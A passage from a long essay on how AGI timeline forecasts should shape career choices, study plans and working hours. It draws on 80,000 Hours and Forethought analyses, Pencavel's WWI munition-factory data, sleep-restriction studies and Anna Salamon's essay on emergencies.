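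The Atlanta student had no definite job lined up, planned to do general work in the field for a while, and admitted that their belief in short timelines was "pretty unprincipled". They meant to decide by the end of 2026. By the Harvard graduate's test, they should probably stay enrolled for now while taking as few classes as the university allows.

However, one commenter on an older post about dropping out thinks that people who must have a plan before they leave will miss the main benefit, which is the chance, perhaps their first, to give their full attention to what they want to do with their lives. That seems right for some people, but a year's leave would give them the same chance.

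Finishing the degree doesn't guarantee a good start either. A Canadian who had just graduated in computer science commented on the Harvard graduate's post that much of the maths had been valuable, but much less of the computing had. They were living on savings, applying for fellowships and studying alone, which is roughly what they would have been doing if they had dropped out.

### Skipping a doctorate

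A doctorate takes longer than most first degrees, and a doctoral student already has a qualification to fall back on. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* puts the length at three to seven years, depending on the country. It argues that people learn fastest from quick feedback, while doctoral students may see their supervisor once a week and wait months or years to find out whether a project worked. It therefore suggests that anyone who mainly wants skills or credibility consider a job instead. Others in AI safety reply that a doctorate trains people to lead research much better than an engineering job or independent work does. Fortune reports that Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, warns on career grounds that doctoral students may be "throwing away" years of their lives.

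Two forum commenters used numbers to debate whether to delay research. One argued that if there is an even chance of transformative AI within ten years, nobody should wait five years before doing research, because the AI could arrive in one year. The other replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a doctorate might plausibly triple its quality.

Suppose the chance of transformative AI is the same every year and reaches 50% over ten years. The chance that it hasn't arrived after a five-year doctorate is then 0.5^(5/10), or about 71%. A student who finishes the doctorate before it arrives can expect as many useful years ahead as they could at the start, so waiting reduces their expected output by 29%. If the doctorate triples the value of each later year, they can expect to produce 3 × 0.71 = 2.1 times as much as they would by starting now. But if the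 chance reaches 50% in two years, the chance that AI hasn't arrived by the end of the doctorate is only about 18%, and they can expect to produce about half as much. The two options are equal if the chance reaches 50% in a little over three years.

This still assumes that a doctoral student achieves nothing before graduating. Someone who gives career advice through PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, hears people say that a PhD is "obviously" ruled out, as though they could have no impact until they finished it. The adviser disagrees, because a doctoral student has some authority, a flexible job that often pays, and a campus full of students who may be willing to help. The adviser used their own doctoral years to organise effective altruists at Harvard. If a student does half as much useful work during the doctorate as they would have in a job, the 0.53 above rises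 to 0.94, and the case against the doctorate nearly disappears, even with a 50% chance of transformative AI in two years.

The tripling is also a guess, and it will vary from person to person. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises people to think less about the median forecast and more about how well they suit a particular doctorate. That seems right if the median forecast is ten years away, since a doctorate then has to improve someone's work by only about 40% to make up for the delay. If it is two years away, the doctorate has to make their work nearly six times as good, unless they do something useful while studying, and very few people can expect that much improvement from any course.

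## How 80,000 Hours and Forethought match people to timelines

80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity where Wiblin works, advises many thousands of readers, from undergraduates to senior officials. Its staff think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, may be only a few years away, but they don't tell everyone to plan for the earliest date.

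### The charity's own bet

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also advised people on many others. In 2025 it decided to focus on helping people work on AGI. Its article *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, people can influence it most easily before laws and norms settle, and the charity thought it could help more people do so in time.

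The decision meant that 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, so those areas would get less attention than before. 80,000 Hours called the decision "taking a bet" and suggested that other people set up organisations to fill some of the gaps. It also said that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI, because people differ in their circumstances and abilities.

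The forecast behind the bet was AGI by 2030 until January 2026, when the staff changed the announcement to say "within the next decade". They had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period more than a 50% probability. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls recording a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened, and says opinion had shifted back toward shorter ones by the time he published it. The strategy stayed the same, and in May 80,000 Hours (2026) still called the dangers of advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". A five-year difference in timelines matters less for choosing a problem than for deciding whether to spend three years training to work on it.

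### Who should take a job now

For that second decision, the advice in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* depends mainly on work experience. People who have worked for a few years, typically those over 25, should spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. If they get one, they should try to excel at it and reconsider after a year or two. If they don't, they should ask people in the field what would best improve their chances over the next 3 to 12 months. People just starting out should apply too, but most will first need one to three years to build a skill such as policy work, information security or machine-learning engineering.

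As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours tells people under 24 to concentrate on career capital and people over 30 to use the skills they have. Those in between could do either. Age is presumably a proxy for how fast someone's ability to help is still growing, but it can be a poor one. The thirty-year-old pharmacist has years of experience but knows nobody in AI policy, so they are nearly a beginner there. Their experience would count for more in work on engineered pandemics, which 80,000 Hours includes among the risks that AI could make worse.

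80,000 Hours also considers whether people should drop everything. It expects there to be unusually good opportunities to help in the one to ten years after AGI arrives, so it advises people to plan for the next 4 to 15 years as a whole. It thinks spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile over that period.

We can check this with some arithmetic. If the person achieves nothing during the year of training, then over T years they produce 1.3 × (T − 1) instead of T. The two are equal when

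T = 1.3/0.3 ≈ 4.3 years.

A year of training raises the total from 15 to 18.2 over 15 years, but lowers it slightly over four years, from 4 to 3.9. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd assumes a 20% gain and says the year is worth it even for someone with only five years left. That is a little generous, since a 20% gain takes six years to break even, but Todd adds that people can often gain more.

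It matters a lot whether the years after AGI count. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that for many purposes he would want plans to pay off before transformative AI. That threshold probably comes later than AGI, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. But if AGI arrives in two years and nothing afterwards counts, the year of training reduces the total from 2 to 1.3.

None of this advice calls for working to one's limit. 80,000 Hours tells readers to look after themselves, since the next ten years might be "a crazy time". It thinks two years of excellent work on something else are probably better than four years of mediocre work on AI, because the excellent work opens up better opportunities. It also warns that knowing whether work on AI helps or harms is extremely hard, and that anyone confident about this probably isn't thinking carefully enough.

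### Todd's graduate and official

In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026, Todd explained why people of different ages should plan differently. He plans around three scenarios. In the first, the leading AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, as their staff expect, and AGI follows by about 2030, or even in 2028 or 2029. In the second, the staff have underestimated the obstacles, and an automated AI researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working and more computing power becomes too expensive, so progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

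Some people argue that everyone should act as if the first scenario were true. The world would be least prepared in that case, so each person's help would matter most. If AGI turns out to be further away, people can find something else to do.

Todd counters that many people can't help much that soon. A student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029. Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years working their way up to a really influential position in government can do perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. So it may be better for the graduate to bet on the second scenario, even though their help might come too late. The official has less left to gain from preparing and can concentrate on the first. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, sums this up as "not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline".

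The freshman's invented 25-fold advantage for studying falls within Todd's range. But Todd is comparing a graduate with an official who *succeeded*, and many people spend ten years in government without gaining much influence. If one graduate in five becomes 50 times as able to help and the other four only 3 times, the average is

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4,

which is still large but near the bottom of the range.

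To combine the two arguments, Todd pictures two curves. A person's ability to help rises over time, while the leverage of that ability falls as more people take up the problem. He says the best year to aim for is where the curves cross, but that point depends on the units. The best year is when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. A tenfold gain in ability over ten years is about 26% a year. If leverage falls by 15% a year, the graduate's impact still grows by about 7% for each year they wait (1.26 × 0.85 = 1.07). An official whose ability grows by only 3% a year loses about 12% of their impact for each year they wait (1.03 × 0.85 = 0.88).

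Todd also thinks people focus on the wrong date. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the important date is when their own impact will peak, which could be some years after AGI, and that everyone should plan at least five or ten years ahead. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) similarly wants people to ask what they can do to shape the outcome, not just what AI can do, but leans more towards short timelines. Even so, tlevin calls a master's degree a relatively flexible investment, because it will be useful if nothing drastic happens before 2029. Research for a later period is riskier, since the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

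Todd's own career complicates the advice a little. In 2016 he wrote a short call for people to work on AI, but he kept building the effective altruism movement because that suited his skills better. Many of those who did move into AI then now hold senior positions in nonprofits, safety teams and governments, and he almost wishes he had done the same. Their success is a good argument for starting early, but they had ten years to become good at the work, and nobody starting in 2026 can count on having that long.

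### What the saved future is worth

Todd compares how much people can achieve by different dates. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published in January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill also ask how much those achievements would be worth. They wrote it for Forethought, a group that studies how the world should prepare for very powerful AI. They compare only the leverage of each timeline, not its probability.

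Their three timelines end when AI systems can do all AI research and development without people. On the short timeline, this happens by the end of 2027, in a world much like the present one, and one of today's leading American companies very likely builds such systems first. On the medium timeline, it happens by the end of 2035, after governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI. America probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it. On the long timeline, it happens by the end of 2045, and the two countries are about equally likely to lead. AI probably improves more slowly on this timeline once it has taken over the research.

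Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to improve the future. Let P be the probability that AI doesn't take over, and V the value of the future if it doesn't. A person can make a takeover less likely, which is worth

(increase in P) × V.

They call this takeover impact. Or the person can make the future better if there is no takeover, for example by making it harder for a few people to seize power with AI's help. That is worth

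P × (increase in V),

which they call trajectory impact. In both cases, success on one problem is worth more if somebody else succeeds on the other.

People usually give two reasons for concentrating on short timelines. Fewer people will have worked on the problem, and the risk of a takeover is higher, so there is more risk to remove. Taylor and MacAskill think both reasons are important. But longer timelines give the people who are already worried more time to build up money and staff, and to work out what to do. Some dangers that now seem serious, such as AI-assisted coups, have had in-depth public analysis only in the last few years. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large.

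A community six times as large can do more about the risk in 2035, but each member makes up a smaller share of the community. This growth can therefore give the movement's leaders a reason to look forward to 2035 but one of its researchers a reason to hurry.

To compare V across timelines, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the probability of four things that a very good future would need, assuming AI doesn't take over:

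| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values having power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those people thinking well and bargaining successfully | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
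| All four | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Each estimate assumes that the conditions in the rows above hold, so multiplying them gives the last row. MacAskill is much more pessimistic than Taylor about values, but only the ratio between each person's estimates for different dates matters here. The future is worth 29% more on the medium timeline than on the short one by Taylor's numbers, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Power is more likely to be concentrated among very few people if AI arrives soon. If it arrives as late as 2045, authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence, and Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates for that date are both well below their estimates for 2035.

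Taylor calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and both say that on another day they might have ranked the short timeline highest. Before the exercise, they expected longer timelines to rank higher. They think the important point is that V belongs in the calculation, which seems right even if every number in the table is wrong.

### Researchers, funders and the 1.5-point threshold

Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the medium timeline would have to lower it by about 1.3 points on the short timeline to do as much good, using Taylor's numbers, or by about 1.5 points using MacAskill's. Hardly anyone can lower the risk by a whole point, but the same ratios apply to a reduction of one in a million.

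Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once would pass this test. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, there will be no time to train many new people, so the work will depend on those who already know how to do it. With more time, others could learn to do some of it.

Taylor and MacAskill advise funders, by contrast, to aim closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because somebody has to start the organisations and train the staff. By 2035 there may be many more good projects to fund. If AI improves more slowly at that stage, funders may also have a long period to pay for AI workers that are as capable as human researchers and still under human control.

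That advice doesn't apply to someone with $5,000 to give. Todd told 80,000 Hours that METR had about 30 excellent projects in mind but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. A small donor could help with that today and would stay far below the limit that worries a billionaire. Even a researcher who should aim at 2027 might sensibly give their savings now, though they would need some of that money if they were wrong about the date.

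For trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour timelines of ten years or more. They think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, which makes a better future more likely, and they can't tell whether improving that future would be easier or harder by then. Someone working to prevent coups should therefore be in less of a hurry than someone working to keep AI under control, even if the two agree on every forecast.

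### How far neglect goes

An earlier analysis, posted to a forum for effective altruists in September 2023, moderately favours focusing on short timelines, mainly because they are neglected. Its author acknowledges that others who read the drafts disagreed, and makes a partial exception for the young and inexperienced.

For its most interesting argument, suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20, and only 500 people will ever work on making it safe. To give both dates the same amount of work, all 500 have to spend the first decade preparing for the earlier date, because if AI doesn't arrive then, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for the later one. Each date then gets 5,000 years of work. Assigning 250 people to each date at the start would give the earlier date 2,500 years and the later one 7,500.

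This makes acting as if time were short look safe, because people can prepare for the later date afterwards, but some work can't wait that long. A politician who might hold national office in 2040 may need to run for a local one soon, and building a strong AI safety community in China would probably take many years. The argument also assumes that the 500 people are still fit to work when the second decade begins. If half of them have burned out, only 2,500 person-years of work will go towards the later date instead of 5,000. People who plan to act as if time were short and adjust later therefore have a particular reason to conserve their energy, because they will need it to adjust.

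A growing field strengthens the case for hurrying. One forum commenter put the growth of the AI safety community at more than 40% a year, expected it to be 10–20% or more when the danger arrives, and so estimated that a year of work now, at least on building the community, is worth three to ten times a year of work a decade later. If so, a graduate would have to become three to ten times as able over that decade to break even by waiting. The person the commenter was answering pointed out that work done just before AGI can draw on a much better idea of what AGI will look like. Experienced researchers may also become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers need direction.

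Higher risk, the other usual reason for favouring short timelines, doesn't always mean that effort achieves more on them. On a logistic curve, a common way to model this, a small fixed effort changes a probability *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the risk is 50% but only about 0.05 when it is 95%. Somebody who thinks takeover is 95% likely on a short timeline and 50% likely on a longer one should therefore expect the same effort to achieve about five times as much on the longer one, so people who see very high risk on short timelines may have more reason to bet on longer ones. If the two risks are instead 20% and 2%, they should expect the effort to achieve about eight times as much on the short timeline.

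### What shorter forecasts change

Forecasts have shortened considerably since Taylor and MacAskill published their note in January. This changes how likely each timeline is, but it doesn't change how much good anyone could do on a given timeline. Let *r* be how many times as much they could reduce the risk of takeover on the short timeline as on the medium one. If those are the only two timelines they are considering, they should aim at the short one when

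*r* > 1.3 to 1.5 × (probability of medium ÷ probability of short).

A researcher who could do twice as much on the short timeline as on the medium one has an *r* of 2. If they think the medium timeline is twice as likely as the short one, they would need an *r* of 2.6 to 3 to focus on the short one, so they should aim at 2035. If new forecasts persuade them that the short timeline is twice as likely, they need only 0.65 to 0.75, so they should switch to 2027, even though their skills haven't changed.

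The pharmacist might be able to do only a tenth as much by the end of 2027 as by 2035. They should aim for 2035 unless they think the short timeline is at least 13 to 15 times as likely, which would be extreme even among the people who made the most alarming recent forecasts.

Leverage does change as time passes, though. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note came out, but in early December 2026 it is less than thirteen months away. That is barely enough time for the shortest training that 80,000 Hours recommends to most beginners, and it leaves almost no time to use it. If the pharmacist also wants to help in case the timeline is short, they will have to do something they already can, such as giving money or writing to a politician.

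## What long hours did to output in First World War munition factories

The argument for all-out effort assumes that working more hours produces more output. We can test that assumption against Britain's munition factories during the First World War, where people worked very long weeks towards an urgent goal and their output could be counted.

In 1915 the commander of the British army in France wanted "munitions, munitions, more munitions". The government suspended its rules on working hours in munition factories, and Sunday work returned. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the Stanford economist John Pencavel reports that men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week and a few worked more than 100. According to *Manual work, technology and industrial health, 1918–39*, munition workers were so tired within a year of the outbreak of war that their productivity was falling.

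In September 1915 the Minister of Munitions, David Lloyd George, set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue, hours and health. The committee wanted to maximize output over months or years, and did not object in principle to any number of hours if workers stayed healthy and efficient. In its early memoranda, reprinted by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917), it complained that employers had started out "sprinting as if for a short race" when the race would be long. Many employers had told the committee that seven days' work produced only six days' output. One firm cut its scheduled week by 13 hours, yet the average time its men actually worked rose from 59½ hours to 60, presumably because they missed fewer shifts.

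The committee recommended a weekly day of rest except in emergencies, and in January 1916 it proposed a limit of 65 to 67 hours a week for men and 60 for women. Factories were slow to follow. In March a peer raised overwork in the House of Lords for what he thought was the fourth time (Hansard, 1916). By the end of the war the committee had decided that its own limits were too high.

### Shorter weeks and more fuses

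H. M. Vernon, a physiologist and investigator for the committee, compared output before and after factories shortened their hours. Most of the workers earned a fixed sum per piece, and the law banned any agreement to hold back output. Vernon took the figures from factory records, so the workers didn't know anyone was studying them. The hours below are those they actually worked, first in late 1915 and then in the spring of 1916.

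| Workers and task | Hours before | Hours after | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women shaping fuse bodies on lathes | 68.2 | 59.7 | +8% |
| 27 men cutting screw threads by hand | 61.5 | 55.4 | +10% |
| 21 women tending thread-cutting machines | 67.4 | 59.3 | −4% |
| 17 youths tending boring machines | 75.6 | 59.4 | −15% |

The women at the lathes produced 8% more while working eight and a half fewer hours. Vernon checked whether greater skill explained the increase, but experienced and newer workers had improved by nearly the same amount. Their tools and materials hadn't changed.

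Long hours did increase the youths' output. Four times a minute they swapped one part for another, which took less than two seconds, and in between they had nothing to do. Vernon thought their output would be highest at 70 hours a week or more. He thought the men cutting threads by hand would produce the most at 56 hours or less.

A short trial can also make long hours look better than they are. In the first six weeks after Christmas, the men cutting threads worked about 51 hours a week and made 9% less than before, but later, at 55 hours, they made 10% more. A manager who had judged the change after six weeks would probably have gone back to the old hours. Another group, 23 men boring shells, went from 48 hours to 60 and made 25% more for three weeks, after which a shortage of material spoiled the comparison.

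### What the sixtieth hour added

Almost a century later, Pencavel combined Vernon's records for four groups of workers. They cover the same four tasks as the table, though with about twice as many thread-cutting men and machine-tending women, and give 122 weekly averages ranging from 24 to 72.5 hours. Pencavel fitted a curve whose shape could change at 49 hours. Output rose in proportion to hours up to that point, then each further hour added less until output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours made about as much as people who worked 56.

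It helps to separate average output, which is the week's total divided by the hours, from marginal output, which is what one more hour adds. Count what a worker made in an hour of a week shorter than 49 hours as 1. In a longer week of H hours, Pencavel's curve then gives a total of about

H − 0.036 × (H − 49)².

| Hours in the week | Total output | Average per hour | Added by one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
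| 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 56 | 54.2 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 55.6 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 63 | 55.9 | 0.89 | about 0 |
| 70 | 54.1 | 0.77 | −0.51 |

In a 60-hour week, the last hour added only about a fifth as much output as a normal hour. Average output per hour obscures this drop because it was still 93% of normal. The negative figure at 70 hours is less certain because few of the weeks were that long. Pencavel prefers the more cautious conclusion that beyond 60 hours, changes in hours made little difference to output.

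If this curve applied to the imaginary person whose four years of 45-hour weeks would save 8,000 lives in expectation, 70-hour weeks would save about 9,600, a gain of 1,600. If impact rose in proportion to hours, the gain would be about 4,400. The estimate of 9,600 also assumes that the person keeps up 70-hour weeks for all four years.

Pencavel found that, for the same total weekly hours, output was about 10% lower when people worked Sundays and had no day off. Adjusting the curve for this moves its peak from 63 hours to 68 and raises the value of the sixtieth hour from 0.21 to 0.43. So some of the apparent damage from long weeks came from the lack of a rest day, and a person who works 60 hours but keeps one day free should expect to lose less.

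Pencavel also writes that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven. That comparison seems to combine the Sunday loss with the curve that ignores Sundays. With the curve that allows for Sundays, the 70-hour week yields only about 10% more output for 46% more hours.

Nobody assigned the hours in these records at random, and some weeks were short because workers were ill or on holiday. The records also leave out people who had already given up the work. Vernon pointed out that the figures cover "the fittest who were strong enough to survive", so the harm to an ordinary worker was probably greater.

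### From fuse bodies to research

Research and policy output can't be counted the way fuse bodies can, so the closest modern evidence comes from jobs that are easier to measure. In *Working hours and productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) studied call-centre agents whose employer set their schedules centrally, so they could compare the same agent on longer and shorter days. Agents took longer over each call when they worked more hours. Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* describes the sample as 332 agents at a Dutch call centre, with 33,123 days of work between them. They averaged under 18 hours a week, so tiredness can slow people down long before they reach 49 hours. But longer calls aren't always worse, and answering calls is more repetitive than most research.

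Sleep experiments are further from ordinary work, but they test attention and memory directly. People can work 70 hours a week without losing sleep, since eight hours a night in bed still leaves them 42 hours a week, or six a day, for everything else. But those who also have a commute or children may sleep less to make time, and cutting two hours a night frees 14 hours a week.

Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost* describes a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, and kept 13 others awake for three days. Every two hours during the day, the volunteers took tests, including a ten-minute test of their reactions to a signal. By the end, the six-hour group had as many lapses of attention as people who had gone one night without sleep, and the four-hour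 group had as many as people who had gone two nights without it. The eight-hour group showed no reliable decline.

The six-hour group didn't notice how far their performance had declined. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* explains that their ratings of their own sleepiness levelled off while their test results kept getting worse. They also felt about as sleepy as the four-hour group, who did much worse on the tests. The munition committee similarly warned in 1916 that bodily sensations are "a fallacious guide" to fatigue. If that is right, feeling fine on six hours of sleep is very little evidence that someone is working well.

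The groups were small, almost all the volunteers were men, and they had no coffee and no work to do. In a second experiment, *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 people spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. The five- and seven-hour groups slowed down and then seemed to level off, so it is unclear whether moderate sleep loss keeps making people worse. But neither group was back to normal after three nights of eight hours.

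Newer studies haven't made short nights look much safer. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, a 2026 experiment, people who had been up for 21 hours on a short-sleep schedule were less alert, thought more slowly and felt less cheerful, while well-rested people stayed fairly steady through a 16-hour day. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*, from 2025, is more encouraging, because young adults' sleep patterns returned to normal after one or two eight-hour nights. But in Van Dongen's experiment, sleep patterns barely changed while performance fell, so normal sleep patterns don't prove that someone is thinking normally.

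We can't tell from these findings where a researcher's 49-hour point is. It could come earlier, because a tired analyst's mistake can ruin a month of work, while a tired lathe worker's spoils one fuse body. The committee also saw more signs of fatigue in managers and foremen than in the people they supervised. It could also come later, because the committee thought that monotony made people tire sooner and that interest in the work helped, and researchers usually have more variety and can stop for a walk. A typical research week probably includes some work like the women's at the lathes and some like the youths'.

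### When a longer week is worth it

Some people do seem to manage long hours. Pencavel also examined 43 women who did what an investigator called the hardest job in shell-making, some for up to 63 hours a week. Their output rose roughly in proportion to their hours across the whole range, although most worked fewer than 49. People also differ in how well they cope with lost sleep. Sletten, Segal and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-Individual Differences in Neurobehavioural Impairment following Sleep Restriction*, found that impairment varied considerably among 43 young adults after two short nights. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, concluded that such differences are a lasting trait. Someone who believes they cope well with lost sleep could be right, but their errors or the amount of work they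 redo would be a better test than how they feel.

Another argument for long hours is that early results may be worth more in a race. Suppose a project would take 26 weeks at 49 hours a week. On Pencavel's curve, someone working 60 hours a week would finish it in about 23 weeks, giving up around 250 hours of free time to finish three weeks sooner. That would be well worth it if legislators were voting in week 24, but not if nobody was waiting for the result. Evidence from the men boring shells suggests that the gain could be larger if the long hours lasted only three weeks, because the men's output per hour hadn't fallen much by then.

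But longer hours aren't the only way to go faster. At one factory, five men who volunteered to work on a Sunday made more in seven working hours than eight weekday men usually made in twelve and a half. The committee doubted that they could keep this up every day, but thought they could do it four days a week. That would come to

4 × 8/5 = 6.4

ordinary days' output per man, with three days off. The volunteers may have been unusually keen or skilled, so this isn't proof that everyone could do it. Still, it is a reason to try working harder for fewer hours before giving up evenings and weekends.

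The best argument for long hours is probably that some overhead stays the same however long a person works. Pencavel notes that the fixed costs of employing each worker, such as recruitment, give firms a reason to lengthen hours. Researchers have fixed demands on their time. Suppose a policy analyst needs 20 hours a week to read new papers, attend meetings and answer messages, and produces output only in the remaining hours. Without fatigue, going from 40 hours to 60 would double their output, from 20 units to 40. With the munition workers' fatigue, output would still rise to 35.6 units, which is 78% more for 50% more time. Two analysts working 30 hours each would produce only 20 units between them.

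This is a strong reason to have one full-time analyst instead of two part-time ones, but a much weaker reason for somebody who already works 60 hours a week to work 70. That person has to spend 20 hours keeping up either way, so the sixtieth hour still adds only 0.21. If the field moves faster and keeping up takes a larger share of the week, short weeks become less useful, but long weeks are no less tiring.

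The analyst may gain more by changing the order of the work. If reading the news and answering messages are more like tending a machine than cutting threads by hand, the analyst can do those tasks when tired and save analysis for when they are rested.

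## Anna Salamon's two tests for acting as if in an emergency

Britain's shell shortage was a real emergency, but factory managers at first acted as if it would soon be over. People who call AI an emergency could make the same mistake. Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, suggests they ask how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it. Various people had told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. Salamon cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2011 and now runs it. The nonprofit teaches ways of thinking and deciding at four- or five-day workshops, and some attendees went on to work on AI risk. She warns that her post mixes straightforward reasoning with personal opinions that are hard to justify.

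### How long the emergency will last

Skipping sleep, meals or exercise gives a person more time today and less energy later. Credit-card debt and favours from friends work in much the same way. Salamon calls this borrowing from the future, and it can make sense if the emergency ends before the consequences set in. Someone who has five hours to solve a problem may do well to stay up, but someone who has a year will probably do better to get their usual sleep tonight.

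Suppose a person works through the night and gets six useful hours of work done, then loses eight hours over the next two days because they are slow and have to redo things. They have gained six hours if the deadline is at nine that morning, but lost two if it is a year away. If they do this every week, they will lose about a hundred hours by the end of the year.

Each reserve has its own time scale. Going without exercise for a week does little harm, but a year without it might do a lot. Savings can last longer than sleep or fitness, but people need to know how long to make them last. If the pharmacist has $30,000 and leaves paid work for an unpaid project, spending $2,500 a month will use up the money in exactly one year. If the emergency lasts three years, the money will run out with two years to go, and the pharmacist will have to go back to a pharmacy job. To cover all three years, they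 would have to spend only about $830 a month.

### How well people know what to do

A person also has to decide how much of their general ability to give up for one task. By general ability, Salamon means what people tend to build up when nothing in particular is forcing them to act, by reading widely, trying new crafts, making friends and looking after their homes. She gives the example of somebody who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage. Working over-long hours at a mind-numbing job may be worth it for them, because they know exactly what will save the home. Salamon calls this having a good map. Someone with a poor map should mostly keep their general abilities, even if the problem is very important and time is short, because those abilities are more likely to be useful than whatever they would gain by giving them up.

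To put rough numbers on this, let *q* be the chance that the task someone has picked is one that matters. Suppose that giving up everything else for it is worth 10 if they picked well and 0 if they didn't, while staying generally capable is worth 4 in either case. Then they should give up everything else only if

10 × *q* > 4,

which means *q* has to be above 40%. For the homeowner it is close to 100%. For someone choosing among dozens of research projects it might be 10%. Higher stakes don't change the answer, since they multiply both sides equally.

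A friend of Salamon's once complained that everybody at a gathering of leading effective altruists seemed to be asking which of 30 organisations the others worked for. Yet they all agreed that none of the 30 had more than a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Those chances add up to at most 3%, and hardly anyone was discussing the other 97%. A 0.1% chance can still be well worth a career, but the people at those organisations have good reason to stay able to notice something better.

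Two commenters on the post pointed out weaknesses in this argument. Ben Pace thought Salamon had treated people's time as split between building general ability and working on a narrow goal, when most of it goes to neither. He thought people watch YouTube and text friends mainly to be happy or raise their status. If he is right, many people could spend several more hours a week on AI without losing much ability. The other, steven0461, asked how an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair could help more with AI than an hour of thinking about AI.

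Salamon didn't answer that question directly. The answer probably depends on how many hours someone has already spent on AI that week. The first is almost certainly worth more than an hour of Egyptology, but the fiftieth may not be. One commenter, who keeps the Jewish Sabbath and spends Saturdays offline, said Saturday was often the most productive day of the week. On a recent Saturday, reading a random paperback had led the commenter to a possibly important problem that few people were working on. This is only one anecdote, and people probably don't report the books that gave them no ideas.

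### Borrowing from the future and waking up

An emergency can also make people stronger. Salamon has heard from one friend who had cancer, and from strangers' accounts, that coming close to death sometimes puts people in touch with what matters to them. She doesn't know how common this is. She suspects that some people are drawn to AI risk because they hope for such a wake-up call. It might give them the courage to have an awkward conversation, see friends now instead of in a future that may not come, or try research that could surprise them.

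Both responses can look like a dramatic life change from the outside, so Salamon suggests checking what happens to a person's long-term abilities. After a wake-up call, people keep their home in a state that is good for them, exercise, study things that help them understand the world, and see through comfortable excuses unusually well. People who are borrowing from the future may rely on stimulants and live in a house nobody else would want to live in. They say they have no time for exercise or textbooks, and they seem too drained to be fully interested in anything new.

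*A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes a mild wake-up call. Thinking about short timelines shook its author out of "certain malaises" and sharpened their appreciation of the world, and they intend to carry on as normal. Salamon's own years at CFAR sound more like borrowing. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (December 2025), she recalls being scared about AI risk all the time. Many staff worked more than 60 hours a week at some point between 2012 and 2020. She judged workshop guests largely by whether they might do AI safety research, give money or spread the group's ideas, and she was too tired to care about any skills they had that might have broadened her horizons.

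These signs don't show what caused the change. One commenter thought depression was common anyway among the people who were burning out, and asked whether they would have neglected themselves whatever they worked on. Salamon agreed that it would be good to find out. A person using these signs should compare their life now with their life before they started worrying about AI, rather than with a healthier friend's.

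### Her verdict on AI, and the goals people postpone

In 2022 Salamon wouldn't have been too surprised if the most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She was more confident that people understood poorly how to make AI safe, and she based her conclusion mostly on that. She thought that many of those burning themselves out on a particular project might do at least as much good by building general abilities, even if they had only five years. She hoped for general resources such as honesty that others could rely on, practice at finishing projects in groups, and deep knowledge of science. She also wanted people to do the obvious experiments and follow advances in AI, as long as they could sustain the effort.

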